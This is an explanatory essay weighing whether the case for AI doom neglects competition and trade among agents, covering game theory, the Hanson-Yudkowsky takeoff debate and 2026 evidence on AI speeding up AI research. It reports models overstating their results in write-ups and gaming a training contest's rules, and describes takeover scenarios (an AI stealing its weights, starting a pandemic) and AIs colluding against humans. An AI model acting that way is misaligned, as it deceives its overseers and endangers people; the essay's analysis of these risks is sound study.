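# Does the case for AI doom neglect competition and cooperation? The criticism and the strongest replies

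## The argument for doom and the complaint that it leaves out other agents

The doom argument is that a superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would cause human extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the fullest popular case for it in their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They define a superhuman AI, or superintelligence, as a machine that outdoes every human at almost every mental task, and they want an international halt to the research that leads to it. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, and Soares is its president.

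Many critics answer that the argument leaves out other agents, meaning anything that chooses actions to pursue a goal. Such an AI would arrive in a world of firms, states, markets and laws, and probably of other AIs about as strong as itself. Any of the agents in that world might resist the AI, trade with it or bargain with it. But this criticism can mean several things, and some versions of it are wrong about what Yudkowsky has written.

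### The steps of the argument

Yudkowsky and Soares write that if anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (quoted in Kraus 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). The argument for this claim has four steps.

The argument begins with training. Engineers train a modern AI rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They start with billions of random numbers, called weights, and a training procedure repeatedly adjusts each one slightly according to whether it helped to produce the right output. The resulting AI works, but nobody can tell how by reading its weights. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) retells the book's analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured early humans who found energy-rich food, and so gave them a taste for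 sugar. Their descendants invented sucralose, which satisfies that taste but contains no energy. On this view, training rewards helpful behaviour but instils whatever drive happened to produce it at the time. If the AI became more powerful, the same drive could lead to different behaviour, such as drugging people so that they express approval. Alignment is the degree to which an AI's goals include what humans want, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect present methods to produce misaligned systems.

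Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object to the analogy between evolution and AI training. They argue that natural selection could shape behaviour only through the genome, while gradient descent, the usual training procedure, acts directly on the whole network. They conclude that what developers train for is a much better guide to what they get than the analogy suggests. Kraus adds that evolution had no engineer who could pause it, try clever tests and change course. This is a serious dispute, but it concerns one system and its makers, and it would be the same if only one AI ever existed.

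MIRI's *The Problem* argues that an AI with almost any long-term goal is more likely to achieve it if nobody switches the AI off or changes its goal, and if it controls as many resources as it can. Alignment researchers call this instrumental convergence. On this argument, humans would be an obstacle because they can switch the AI off and they use land and energy. The AI could harm them without malice, just as people clear orangutans' forests even though most people wish orangutans well.

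Here the AI's neighbours begin to matter, because the usefulness of resources does not settle how to get them. Suppose that taking everything by force is worth *V* to the AI and succeeds with probability *p*. Fighting costs *C* either way, failure brings nothing, and peaceful dealing brings *S*. Then force is the better choice only if

*p* × *V* − *C* > *S*.

Suppose an AI would gain *V* = 100 by winning a fight, lose *C* = 5 by fighting whether or not it wins, and gain *S* = 40 by making a deal. If its chance of winning, *p*, is 90 percent, it expects 85 from fighting, so it attacks. If *p* is 40 percent, it expects only 35 and does better with the deal. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a world in which *p* is close to 1, *C* is trivial and humans can offer almost nothing. Other strong agents would lower *p* and raise *C*, and agents with something useful to offer would raise *S*.

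The next step in the argument is that *p* is close to 1. Yudkowsky and Soares liken the fight to cavalry from 1825 meeting a modern army. Chips switch far faster than neurons fire, software can copy itself in minutes, and a superintelligence could invent weapons that no human would anticipate. Stockfish, a top chess program, will predictably beat an amateur even though nobody can predict which moves it will use. Three chapters of the book tell of an AI called Sable that steals a copy of its own weights, starts a pandemic, improves itself and completes a takeover, seizing control from humans against their will.

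The argument so far compares one AI with humanity. Kraus points out that billions of competent AI agents could exist by the time a full superintelligence appears, and that they, like the billions of humans, might want to stop any single agent from taking over. Barnett and colleagues give Microsoft as an example of an agent with middling power, since nobody could easily shut it off but it could not easily conquer the world. They expect AIs to pass through that middle range too. An AI could be smarter than each of the agents around it and still lack a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one agent or coalition to overpower all the others.

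The last step in the argument is that engineers will not get a chance to learn from failure. Yudkowsky and Soares divide history into a "before", when an AI is too weak to kill everyone, and an "after", when it would succeed if it tried. Engineers can test their methods only in the "before" period, but those methods have to work on the first attempt in the "after" period.

That division looks sharpest when one system crosses it alone. There may be other chances in a multipolar world, where there are several powerful AIs or AI-backed groups and none can overpower the rest. Beren Millidge argues in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) that developers in such a world could learn from a flawed first AI and build better successors. Enough aligned AIs could also contain a rogue one, much as societies contain criminals, as long as attack is not much easier than defence.

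Yudkowsky and Soares answer the hope that AI will develop slowly enough to manage with an analogy to people trying to enslave young dragons. Whether the dragons grow fast or slowly, once they mature "they will all look at each other and nod and then roast you". Barnett and colleagues, who quote the line, object that dragons do not exist and so provide no evidence about how the speed of growth affects safety. That objection is fair as a point about evidence, but the story has several dragons, and the danger comes from their acting together. So the doom argument does not strictly require a lone AI. At the conflict step, it requires either an AI so far ahead that its rivals do not matter, or rivals that matter but will not side with humans.

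### Four complaints under one name

*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review in Reason, states the complaint most plainly. It argues that an AI that must engage with the real world will meet markets, societies and ecosystems that push back, so it will face "a multiagent game with radical uncertainty" rather than a puzzle it can solve alone.

The reviewer's argument proves less than the reviewer wants. Uncertainty hampers everyone, and the side that copes with it better wins. Stockfish beats human players without calculating every line of a chess game. Ecosystems don't support the argument well either, since they responded to human intervention for thousands of years without stopping it. A neighbour constrains an AI only if it can withhold something the AI needs or make the AI lose a lot by attacking. Critics have made at least four separate complaints about whether anyone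 could do that to a superintelligence.

One complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares assume a single AI. Clara Collier argues in *More Was Possible* (2025) that their policy proposals reflect a belief that the danger will come from one superintelligence that other systems cannot monitor or counter. She says their book devotes very little space to how this would come about. Millidge thinks most discussion of AI, at least until recently, made the same assumption, which he calls AI monotheism.

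The two critics disagree, though, over *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published the same year as the book. Collier cites it as a forecast with several competing AIs. Millidge classes it as monotheism, because in the end either one AI wins or the two strongest form a coalition and split the world. Both readings are reasonable. A scenario that starts with several AIs may not end with several, so a critic who points to the number of AI companies today has not yet shown that a balance of power would last.

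A different complaint, about *S* in the inequality above, is that Yudkowsky and Soares overlook what an AI could gain from humans by trade or compromise. In AI Impacts' *We don't trade with ants*, Katja Grace argues that the strong can have reason to negotiate even when they can steal. She argues that trade creates new value by matching one party's needs with what the other can do, and that theft can generally replace it only in a zero-sum world, where one side's gain is always the other's loss. Even ants could do jobs that people would pay for, such as cleaning crevices and pipes.

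Yudkowsky and Soares do not overlook the objection that humans could be trading partners. *Resources for Chapter 5*, a page of their book's online supplement, confirms that they answer it in the book. One of their central replies is that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, and a critic has to show that this reply fails.

Other critics grant that Yudkowsky and Soares allow for many AIs, but question their prediction that the AIs would cooperate with one another and leave humans out. One hope is that an AI that cheated humans would get a bad reputation and lose partners. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, Yudkowsky and Soares mention the hope that reputation would make AIs value fairness, and reject it. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the same supplement, explains why cheating humans need not hurt an AI's reputation. Nobody who sees a farmer take eggs from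 a hen concludes that the farmer is a thief, and two AIs could likewise respect each other's property and ignore ours without contradiction. AIs might also inspect one another's minds for honesty, or two of them might build a third AI that both trust. Humans lack the skill to take part in such deals or to tell when they are being cheated.

Kraus answers that alignment may be easier than Yudkowsky and Soares think, and that it might not have to be perfect to prevent widespread collusion, which here usually means AIs cooperating at humans' expense. His reply depends on the training step, so the dispute over other agents is not wholly separate from the dispute over training. If it is easier to give AIs decent goals, they are less likely to all side against humans.

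The remaining complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares treat safety as a property of one system, when outcomes depend on interactions among many systems. The Reason reviewer finds this reassuring because markets predict and steer, and they have brought prosperity even though nobody fully understands or controls them. Millidge sees real advantages in a world of many AIs but also describes how competition could spoil it. If AIs that spend part of their effort on helping people grow more slowly than AIs that spend everything on growth, the second group ends up with most of the resources, even if nearly every AI started out well aligned. So if interaction decides the outcome, well-aligned AIs could still produce a bad one, just as misaligned AIs could produce a good one.

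### Payoffs, equilibria and two small games

Arguments about many agents are easier to follow with some game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one party, counting everything that party cares about. An equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each party, where no party can raise its payoff by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium may not be good for anyone, and a game can have more than one.

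In this example, each of two AI developers, A and B, can either wait and test its next system properly or rush it out. Each cell of the table lists A's payoff first.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B waits | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A rushes** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If developer B waits, developer A gets 3 by waiting and 5 by rushing. If B rushes, A gets 0 by waiting and 1 by rushing. So A rushes whatever it expects of B, and B reasons the same way. They end up with 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had waited. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and mutual rushing is its only equilibrium. Changing the payoffs can fix this. A fine of 3 for rushing, for example, turns the 5 into 2 and the 1 into −2, so waiting is best whatever the other does. Better information does not help, because both developers already understand the situation perfectly.

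Now suppose that a developer who rushes ahead of a careful rival gains much less, perhaps because a badly tested system is likely to hurt its owner too. That gain falls from 5 to 2, and nothing else changes.

| Assurance game | B waits | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A rushes** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now does best by doing whatever B does. If B waits, A gets 3 by waiting and 2 by rushing, and if B rushes, A gets 0 by waiting and 1 by rushing. Both waiting and both rushing are equilibria, and which one they reach depends on trust. If A thinks B will wait with probability *q*, waiting is worth 3*q* to A and rushing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*) = *q* + 1, so waiting is better when *q* is above one half. If rushing while B waits were worth 2.5 instead of 2, A would need to be more than two-thirds sure that B will wait. In this game, a credible promise or an inspection can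 get both sides to wait without any fine.

Many disagreements about AI are about which payoff table fits the situation. In AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), a podcast interview, Salib describes a game between humans and misaligned AIs. In its peaceful outcome, the two sides ignore each other, with humans using resources for their own goals and the AIs collecting theirs elsewhere, perhaps from Jupiter. This peace is not an equilibrium if either side would get more by attacking while the other stayed peaceful, say 5 instead of 3. If attacking would bring less than peace, the peace can hold as long as each side trusts the other to keep it.

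### Did Yudkowsky forget that there would be other agents?

The crudest form of the complaint is that Yudkowsky imagined a single AI and never thought about other agents. Critics do sometimes write as if he had only ever considered a lone AI. In a talk, *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), Millidge calls AI monotheism the "standard LessWrong/Yudkowsky-style story", LessWrong being the online forum that Yudkowsky founded.

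The complaint is wrong if it means that Yudkowsky has not considered other agents. He spent years on decision theory, the study of what it is rational to choose, and much of that work concerns agents in a prisoner's dilemma who can predict each other. He co-wrote a 2014 paper on programs that cooperate by reading each other's code. His 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria* is about coordination failure, in which many people can see a better arrangement but none can reach it alone. The second equilibrium of the assurance game is a small example.

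Rivals also appear in his arguments about AI. In *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect doom that he first posted in 2022 and that MIRI hosts, he warns that within two years of the leading developer gaining the power to destroy the world, five others will have it too. He concludes that one cautious developer cannot save everyone by holding back. He also considers a world that contains humanity and twenty superintelligences with different goals. Its "natural and obvious equilibrium", he writes, is that "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity".

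So he did consider many agents, and he made a bold claim about them. Calling an outcome an equilibrium means only that no party would leave it unilaterally once there. That doesn't mean the world would get there, or that there is no other equilibrium in which humans keep a place. A critic can accept that AIs excluding humans would be stable and still doubt that a world that starts with human laws, human owners and AIs working for both would end up there.

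Yudkowsky and Soares are also less committed to a lone AI than their critics suggest. They write in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* that whether a single AI will dominate is "a hard call", while they consider human extinction an easy one. They also define "a single AI" unusually broadly, as any amount of machinery that does not seriously compete with itself, so a million copies working towards the same end are one AI. By that definition, a crowded market could contain very few AIs if most of its systems were copies of a handful of models with shared aims. A critic who says there will be billions of AIs therefore needs to say how many separate interests they would have.

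The complaint is partly right about the book, because Sable's world is remarkably passive. Kraus notes that it has no meaningful AI regulation, that intelligence agencies blame human hackers for Sable's cyberattacks, and that a plague lasts for years without anyone suspecting an AI. He has to go to the online supplement for the book's answer on collusion. Someone who read only the printed story could reasonably conclude that one AI had defeated a world that never responded.

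The remaining dispute is whether Yudkowsky's assumptions about other agents are right, though he may not need all of them. Collier reports his view that his arguments do not depend on a fast takeoff, a rapid jump from subhuman to superhuman ability on most or all intellectual tasks. She disagrees. Without some such jump, she finds it very hard to believe either that doom is certain or that every attempt to prevent it must fail. If AI does advance gradually and several systems remain about equally capable, the argument depends almost entirely on the prediction that they would side with one another against humans. If that prediction is doubtful, the argument requires one AI to get far ahead of its rivals, a possibility Hanson and Yudkowsky were already debating in 2008.

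## Whether one AI could outgrow all its rivals

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued for weeks on a blog about whether one AI could outgrow the rest of the world. Their posts make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is slang for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly. Both men expected machines to speed up growth enormously, and Hanson guessed that the world economy might come to double as often as once a month to once a week. They disagreed about locality, meaning whether that growth would spread across an economy or stay inside one project.

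Hanson thought that innovations are mostly small and leak between competitors, so everyone would grow more or less together. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to improve its own design could outgrow everyone else. Hanson later described the scenario he doubted in his book *The Age of Em*, in a passage that Luke Muehlhauser quotes. In that scenario, a small team finds one big innovation in its AI's architecture, which quickly leads the team and the AI to several more. Soon they are better at innovation or theft than the rest of the world combined, even though everyone else, including other AIs, is also innovating and guarding against theft.

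Hanson took Yudkowsky to mean that this would happen within about a week. Yudkowsky answered that his argument would still hold if the rise took two years. Hanson said that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought two years of secrecy would be difficult but "hardly unheard-of".

### What widens a lead and what narrows it

Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, the computer pioneer whose team gave the first public demonstration of the mouse in 1968, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart wanted to build tools that would help his team build better tools. If a small group could ever take off by improving its own ability to improve, his seemed a good candidate. Yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually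 accumulate across a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought the example lacked the crucial element, because Engelbart's tools never improved the brains of the people designing them.

During the debate Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. These are the ones that bear most on AI:

| Condition | Effect on the leader's margin |
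|---|---|
| Earlier wins make later wins easier | Widens it |
| Seizing and defending a resource costs far less than it is worth | Widens it |
| Quality depends on a few crucial design choices | Widens it |
| Laws stop competitors from sharing information or standards | Widens it |
| Competitors need inputs from one another | Narrows it, since suppliers share the winner's gains |
| Competitors can find out what the leader is doing | Narrows it |
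| Competitors build to common standards | Narrows it, since they can use what they learn |
| Antitrust law limits how much one party can win | Narrows it |

He added that having more competitors narrows the gap between the best and the second best but widens the gap between the best and the average. Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on the list but wanted to add "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement. He focused mostly on this factor.

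Hanson distinguished an AI's architecture, meaning its few most important design features, from its content, the many small parts and pieces of knowledge that fill in the design. If AIs improve mainly by gathering content, and many developers share it, the whole industry may grow fast, but it is hard to see how one project would pull far ahead. He thought a project could do that through architecture alone only if it had a long chain of deep insights, each powerful enough to lead to the next. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it by about a million, but Hanson guessed that going from unimportant to world-conquering would take about sixty doublings.

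Yudkowsky replied that an AI would improve in stages. It might take years to bring an AI to the critical point. The AI would then have to improve a hundredfold to a millionfold to reach advanced nanotechnology, and it would keep growing after that. He also doubted that improvements would spread from one AI to another. Two AIs with different designs would store even a simple concept in different forms, so an AI could change its own code far more easily than it could sell the change to another AI. Hanson answered that new technologies usually start with many incompatible designs and then converge on standards, after which loners who start from scratch rarely beat groups that share.

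Eighteen years later, Hanson looks closer to the truth about sharing. Nearly all leading language models use versions of one published design, the transformer, and their developers constantly learn from one another. But he called it "pure fantasy" that raw data and the right mathematical architecture could produce human-level intelligence, and training on huge amounts of text has come close to doing that. In his defence, the text includes much of the accumulated human content he said an AI would need. Yudkowsky was right that an AI good enough for a demanding job such as biology research could probably learn many other jobs too.

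Hanson also expected the first human-level machines to be copies of human brains, which machine learning has made less likely. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, this is one reason Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who revived some of Hanson's arguments in 2018 and added his own, became the leading defender of gradual growth.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

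Yudkowsky's side of the dispute depends on what *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) calls returns on cognitive reinvestment. An AI can use its thinking ability to get itself more computers, faster chips or better algorithms. The return is how much thinking ability it gains, which it can then reinvest in the same way.

Yudkowsky illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron that splits an atom releases more neutrons, and *k* is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out. In Chicago *k* was 1.0006 and the reaction doubled every two minutes, which was slow only because a small share of the neutrons emerged late. If the neutrons released immediately had produced the same *k* on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. A small change in the return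 can therefore make a huge difference to the speed. Yudkowsky warned that he did not mean the reactor as evidence about AI.

With *k* below 1, an AI soon runs out of easy improvements, and each further gain takes exponentially more computing power. With *k* slightly above 1, AI adds to economic growth gradually, and no single system contributes more than a small part of the world's progress. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this second view to Hanson, but he himself expected *k* to be far above 1. Human ancestors became much more intelligent without evolution having to work exponentially harder at each stage. Humans then invented farming, science and computers but couldn't use the gains to give themselves bigger or faster brains, whereas an AI could.

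In an earlier post, *Hard takeoff*, Yudkowsky (2008) argued that a process that feeds on itself should either peter out or explode, because the exact rate of diminishing returns needed to keep it on a human timescale is unlikely. One reader objected that the growth rate in his equation could take any value, so the mathematics doesn't separate "slow" from "fast". Another pointed out that humans would do all the improving for years, and that even afterwards the AI would rely on the human economy for parts. These are good objections. Yudkowsky gave no estimate of the growth rate, and he conceded that no mathematics could predict the path in numbers. His argument makes a sudden rise plausible but doesn't establish how likely one is.

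### How a lead in months becomes a lead in power

Suppose that project A is six months ahead of project B, both follow the same path, and A's capability at month 0 is 1. Under steady growth, if capability doubles every 12 months, A's capability after *t* months is 2^(*t*/12). B is always where A was six months earlier, so A is always about 1.41 times as capable as B.

Now suppose that more capable systems also improve faster, so that doubling capability doubles its percentage growth rate. One simple version of this is

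*dC*/*dt* = *C*²/24, which gives *C* = 24/(24 − *t*).

The first doubling takes 12 months, the next takes 6, then 3, then 1.5. B still trails by exactly six months.

| Month | A's lead under steady growth | A's capability when growth speeds up | B's capability when growth speeds up | A's lead when growth speeds up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.41 times | 2 | 1.33 | 1.5 times |
| 18 | 1.41 times | 4 | 2 | 2 times |
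| 21 | 1.41 times | 8 | 2.67 | 3 times |
| 22.5 | 1.41 times | 16 | 3.2 | 5 times |

B has done nothing wrong and has lost no time, but its rival has gone from 1.5 times its capability to 5 times in less than a year. (The formula reaches infinity at month 24. No real system would, because chips, power stations and experiments take time.)

Growth doesn't have to keep accelerating for one AI to get far ahead of its rivals. If capability doubled every month, a six-month lead would be six doublings, or a factor of 64. The size of the gap depends on how many doublings fit into the lead, so reinvestment alone does not prove Yudkowsky's case. Compound interest is reinvestment too, and at a constant rate the ratio between two equally good investors' wealth stays the same for ever.

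Leaks reduce A's lead. Suppose B learns enough from A's papers, products and former employees to trail by two months instead of six. At month 22.5, A is then about 2.3 times as capable as B, instead of 5 times. But A still reaches a fivefold lead one month later, at month 23.5. If growth keeps speeding up, the leaks Hanson describes can hold the ratio down only if they shorten B's delay as fast as the doubling time shrinks.

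### How large a lead would be decisive

Whether being five times as capable as its rivals would give an AI a decisive strategic advantage depends on what the extra capability can do and how well the rivals can defend themselves. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that an AI might turn a lead into control more easily than a human organisation could. All its parts would share one goal, so it would waste less effort on internal conflict and have no disloyal staff to leak its secrets. Even rivals who discovered its method would need time to switch to it.

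*Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, a student dissertation (Wu, 2022), reviews these arguments and replies that gaining the power to resist usually takes less time than gaining the power to dominate. Scientists in Germany discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and the United States tested a bomb in 1945 but even then did not gain control of the world.

The history of the atomic bomb supports both sides. The American lead lasted four years, and a more ruthless government might have achieved far more with it. Bostrom argued that the doubts and political limits that restrain people need not restrain an AI. But the United States would have needed many bombs, aircraft and soldiers to rule the world, and a brilliant design does not supply those. An AI would be much better placed to outgrow its rivals if it could build its own factories in days than if it had to order parts.

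Matthew Barnett, one of the critics of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* discussed earlier, prefers to start from how wealth is usually distributed among people, power among nations and revenue among firms. These distributions are very unequal, with a few parties far above the rest, but one party rarely holds more than about 80 percent of the total. He concludes that one AI, or one united group of AIs, is unlikely to be able to take over easily, though he has put the chance of a catastrophic takeover in the next fifty years at perhaps 10 percent.

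The obvious reply is that he left out biological species. Humans dominate the other large animals, and no alliance or balance of power among gorillas, wolves and elephants prevented it. If a superintelligence is to humans as humans are to gorillas, then the distribution of revenue among firms is a poor guide to whether one AI could outgrow its rivals.

Hanson's list of factors is a better guide to which comparison is right than a count of examples. A firm can hire its rival's engineers or buy its rival's product and take it apart, but gorillas could not learn from human inventions in these ways. Hanson noted that our form of life seems to have wiped out every other form, while the farming and industrial revolutions left much smaller gaps between winners and losers. He attributed the difference mainly to information leaking more easily during those revolutions. AI developers today are like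 the firms because they can learn from each other, so Barnett's comparison is the better one for judging whether one developer's AI will dominate the others.

Humanity's conquest of the gorillas is a worrying precedent for AIs as a group, but it gives much less support to the idea that one AI could defeat all the rest. Billions of humans took part while competing and often fighting among themselves, and gorillas got no benefit from the competition.

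### How close the leaders are in 2026

The public evidence so far shows small leads that do not last. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 when it came out on November 9, 2026, according to that month's issue of Epoch's newsletter. The previous best was 169, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so Fable's five-point lead equaled about four months of progress at that rate. Eight days after Fable 5.2 came out, Epoch reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it.

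The July issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, spent longer at the top of the index than any other model. If the front-runner were already pulling away, later leaders should be staying on top for longer.

The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are mostly Chinese and only some months behind the leading closed models. This gives everyone else access to increasingly capable AI, but as the growth example shows, a lag of some months is reassuring only if progress continues at roughly its present speed. If capability began to double every few weeks, the same lag would mean a very large gap in capability.

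Published scores also leave out the strongest systems. Axios reported on November 24, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones. A near tie between public products could therefore hide a large gap between laboratories, but it may not, since both companies have such models and the public doesn't know which is ahead. Rivals also gain less from an unreleased model. They can use a model that is on sale to write their own code, and they can study its answers. If a company uses its best model only for its own research, the benefits stay inside the company, as Yudkowsky expected, unless staff or spies carry them out.

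### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

In the growth example, the lead becomes dangerous only when capability raises the rate of growth. AI now does much of the work of AI research. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, concluded in May that AI had become good enough to automate coding, a major component of that research, which speeds up the people who do it. OpenAI then went further. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes one model carrying out another's post-training, the later stage of training that turns a raw model into a usable product.

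But speeding up one part of a job may not speed up the whole job much. If researchers spend half their time coding and AI cuts that time to zero, they work at most twice as fast. They still have to choose experiments, wait for scarce computers to run them and work out what the results mean.

Google DeepMind's experience fits this. In October 2026 the company reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*. Its internal measure of capability had risen steadily, and a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

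Then, in an interview published on November 29, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements seem to conflict, but they don't strictly contradict each other. By recursive self-improvement he meant AI systems helping scientists to design, train and debug their successors, which is much weaker than an AI doing it alone. If the remaining improvements were getting harder to find, that help could be essential and still only keep progress on its old trend. Something could also have changed between October and November. But a measured trend is better evidence of the rate of growth than an executive's remark in an interview.

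Anthropic's account is more dramatic. According to The Decoder, the company said in June that humans made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction, and that Claude could handle the incremental work between major shifts in method. Anthropic also said that no AI could yet design its successor without human help. Its figure is hard to compare with DeepMind's 88 percent, which counts code changes, and neither figure measures how much faster research gets done.

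Epoch AI tested something closer to Yudkowsky's recursion in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method, so their scores are weaker evidence of the ability to invent one.

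Models do better when a task has a clear score. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train a small image classifier to 94 percent accuracy as quickly as possible on one chip. Claude Fable 5 did best, though it was also very good at gaming the rules. Speeding up a known procedure is useful, but it falls far short of the deep insights into architecture that Yudkowsky had in mind.

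All this seems to count against one of his 2008 predictions. He thought that programmers should not be able to push an AI to human level, then to the level of a very smart human and slightly beyond, with its intelligence rising smoothly throughout. AI has since proved famous open conjectures in mathematics, and the capability trends still look fairly smooth. He could reply that he expected rapid growth to begin when an AI could do AI theory as human researchers do, and Epoch's test suggests that the models it tried could not yet do this. That is a fair defence, but it means that the decisive evidence may arrive only shortly before the event it is supposed to predict.

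Even a sharp speed-up in AI research might take time to affect the wider world. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but they see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. If they are right, a leading developer would have to win over customers, redesign workplaces and satisfy regulators before its lead brought it wealth or power, and rivals could use that time to catch up.

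Their argument is strong for an AI that gains power by being useful, but weaker for one that steals computers or breaks into weapons systems, because that AI doesn't need its victims to reorganise first. The single-AI route to doom now depends heavily on that kind of shortcut and on a speed-up in research that the trends don't yet clearly show.

### If no AI pulls away

Evidence from 2026 makes it less likely, at least for now, that one AI will outgrow all the others. That weakens the version of the doom argument in which a lone system defeats a world of slower rivals. Sable needed a larger lead than the small ones developers now have over each other. Those small leads have other consequences, including for how much each developer spends on safety.

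Yudkowsky anticipated this retreat in 2008, when he told Hanson that it is much easier to argue that AIs will not zoom ahead of one another than that AIs as a group will not zoom ahead of humans. Developers may be able to copy an improvement from one AI to another, but they can't install it in a human brain. He compared humans in such an economy to a country that can't receive investment or adopt new technology.

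If leakage in the growth example is perfect, A and B are always equal, and by month 22.5 each has grown sixteenfold, while a human without AI help is still at 1. Humans with AIs that faithfully work for them would grow too, so this gap threatens them only if enough of the powerful AIs are misaligned or stop obeying. *Biological humans and the rising tide of AI* adds that even a slow, peaceful rise of AI shared among many organisations could make keeping humans alive a less and less profitable use of resources.

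If ten AIs each held a tenth of the world's power, no single AI could defeat the rest, but any six together might, so a coalition could still have a decisive strategic advantage. Hanson thought AIs would hold back from attacking humans because they would need the same legal institutions to keep peace among themselves. Yudkowsky already thought in 2008 that the AIs would easily agree to leave humans out, and he later made the same point with his example of the twenty superintelligences.

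## Whether a far stronger AI would gain from trading with humans

AIs that could overpower humans would do better to use force only if *p* × *V* − *C* is greater than *S*, the value of dealing with people peacefully. Many critics of the doom argument think *S* would stay high because of comparative advantage, which is the ability to make something while giving up less other output than another party would, even when worse at making everything. If humans will always have a comparative advantage in something, they say, an AI will always gain by trading with them.

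### What comparative advantage proves

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky explains the theorem behind this hope with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Freedonia takes 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania is slower at both, taking 10 hours to make a batch of either.

| | Freedonia makes | Freedonia's hours | Sylvania makes | Sylvania's hours |
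|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without trade | 30 hot dogs, 30 buns | 26 | 30 hot dogs, 30 buns | 50 |
| With trade | 15 hot dogs, 60 buns | 25 | 45 hot dogs, no buns | 45 |

With trade, Freedonia swaps 30 of its buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs. Both countries end up with what they wanted, and Freedonia saves one hour of work and Sylvania saves five. The swap works because Freedonia could make 2.25 buns in the time it takes to make a hot dog, while Sylvania could make only 1.5. Sylvania therefore gives up fewer buns for each hot dog it makes. Any exchange rate between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hot dog leaves both countries better off, and here the rate is 2.

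"Better off" means better off than each country would be on its own. The theorem therefore holds only if conquest isn't an option, so that both countries go on existing, keep their land and workers, and are left alone if they refuse to trade.

Adding that option can change the answer. Suppose the numbers in the table were acres of land instead of hours of work. Trade would save Freedonia one acre, while conquering Sylvania would gain it 50, and Freedonia gets more out of an acre than Sylvania does. Both countries would still be better off trading than in isolation, but Freedonia would gain more by invading, unless it lost the equivalent of 49 acres or more in the war.

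### The case for trade

The economics writer Noah Smith makes the best-known optimistic argument in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). He accepts that AI may become better than humans at every task, but still thinks that most people could have well-paid jobs. He gives the example of a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary but hires the secretary anyway, because an hour he spends typing is an hour he can't spend on deals.

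An AI can copy itself, so its time isn't limited the way a person's is, but every copy needs computing power. The world will have a finite amount of computing power at any moment, and people will have to choose what to use it for. Smith imagines that, with a certain amount of it, an AI could produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces only $200 in the same hour. Together they produce $2,200 if the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient, but only $1,000 if the AI sees the patient and the human does nothing. So it makes sense to hire the human, even though the AI is five times as good a doctor.

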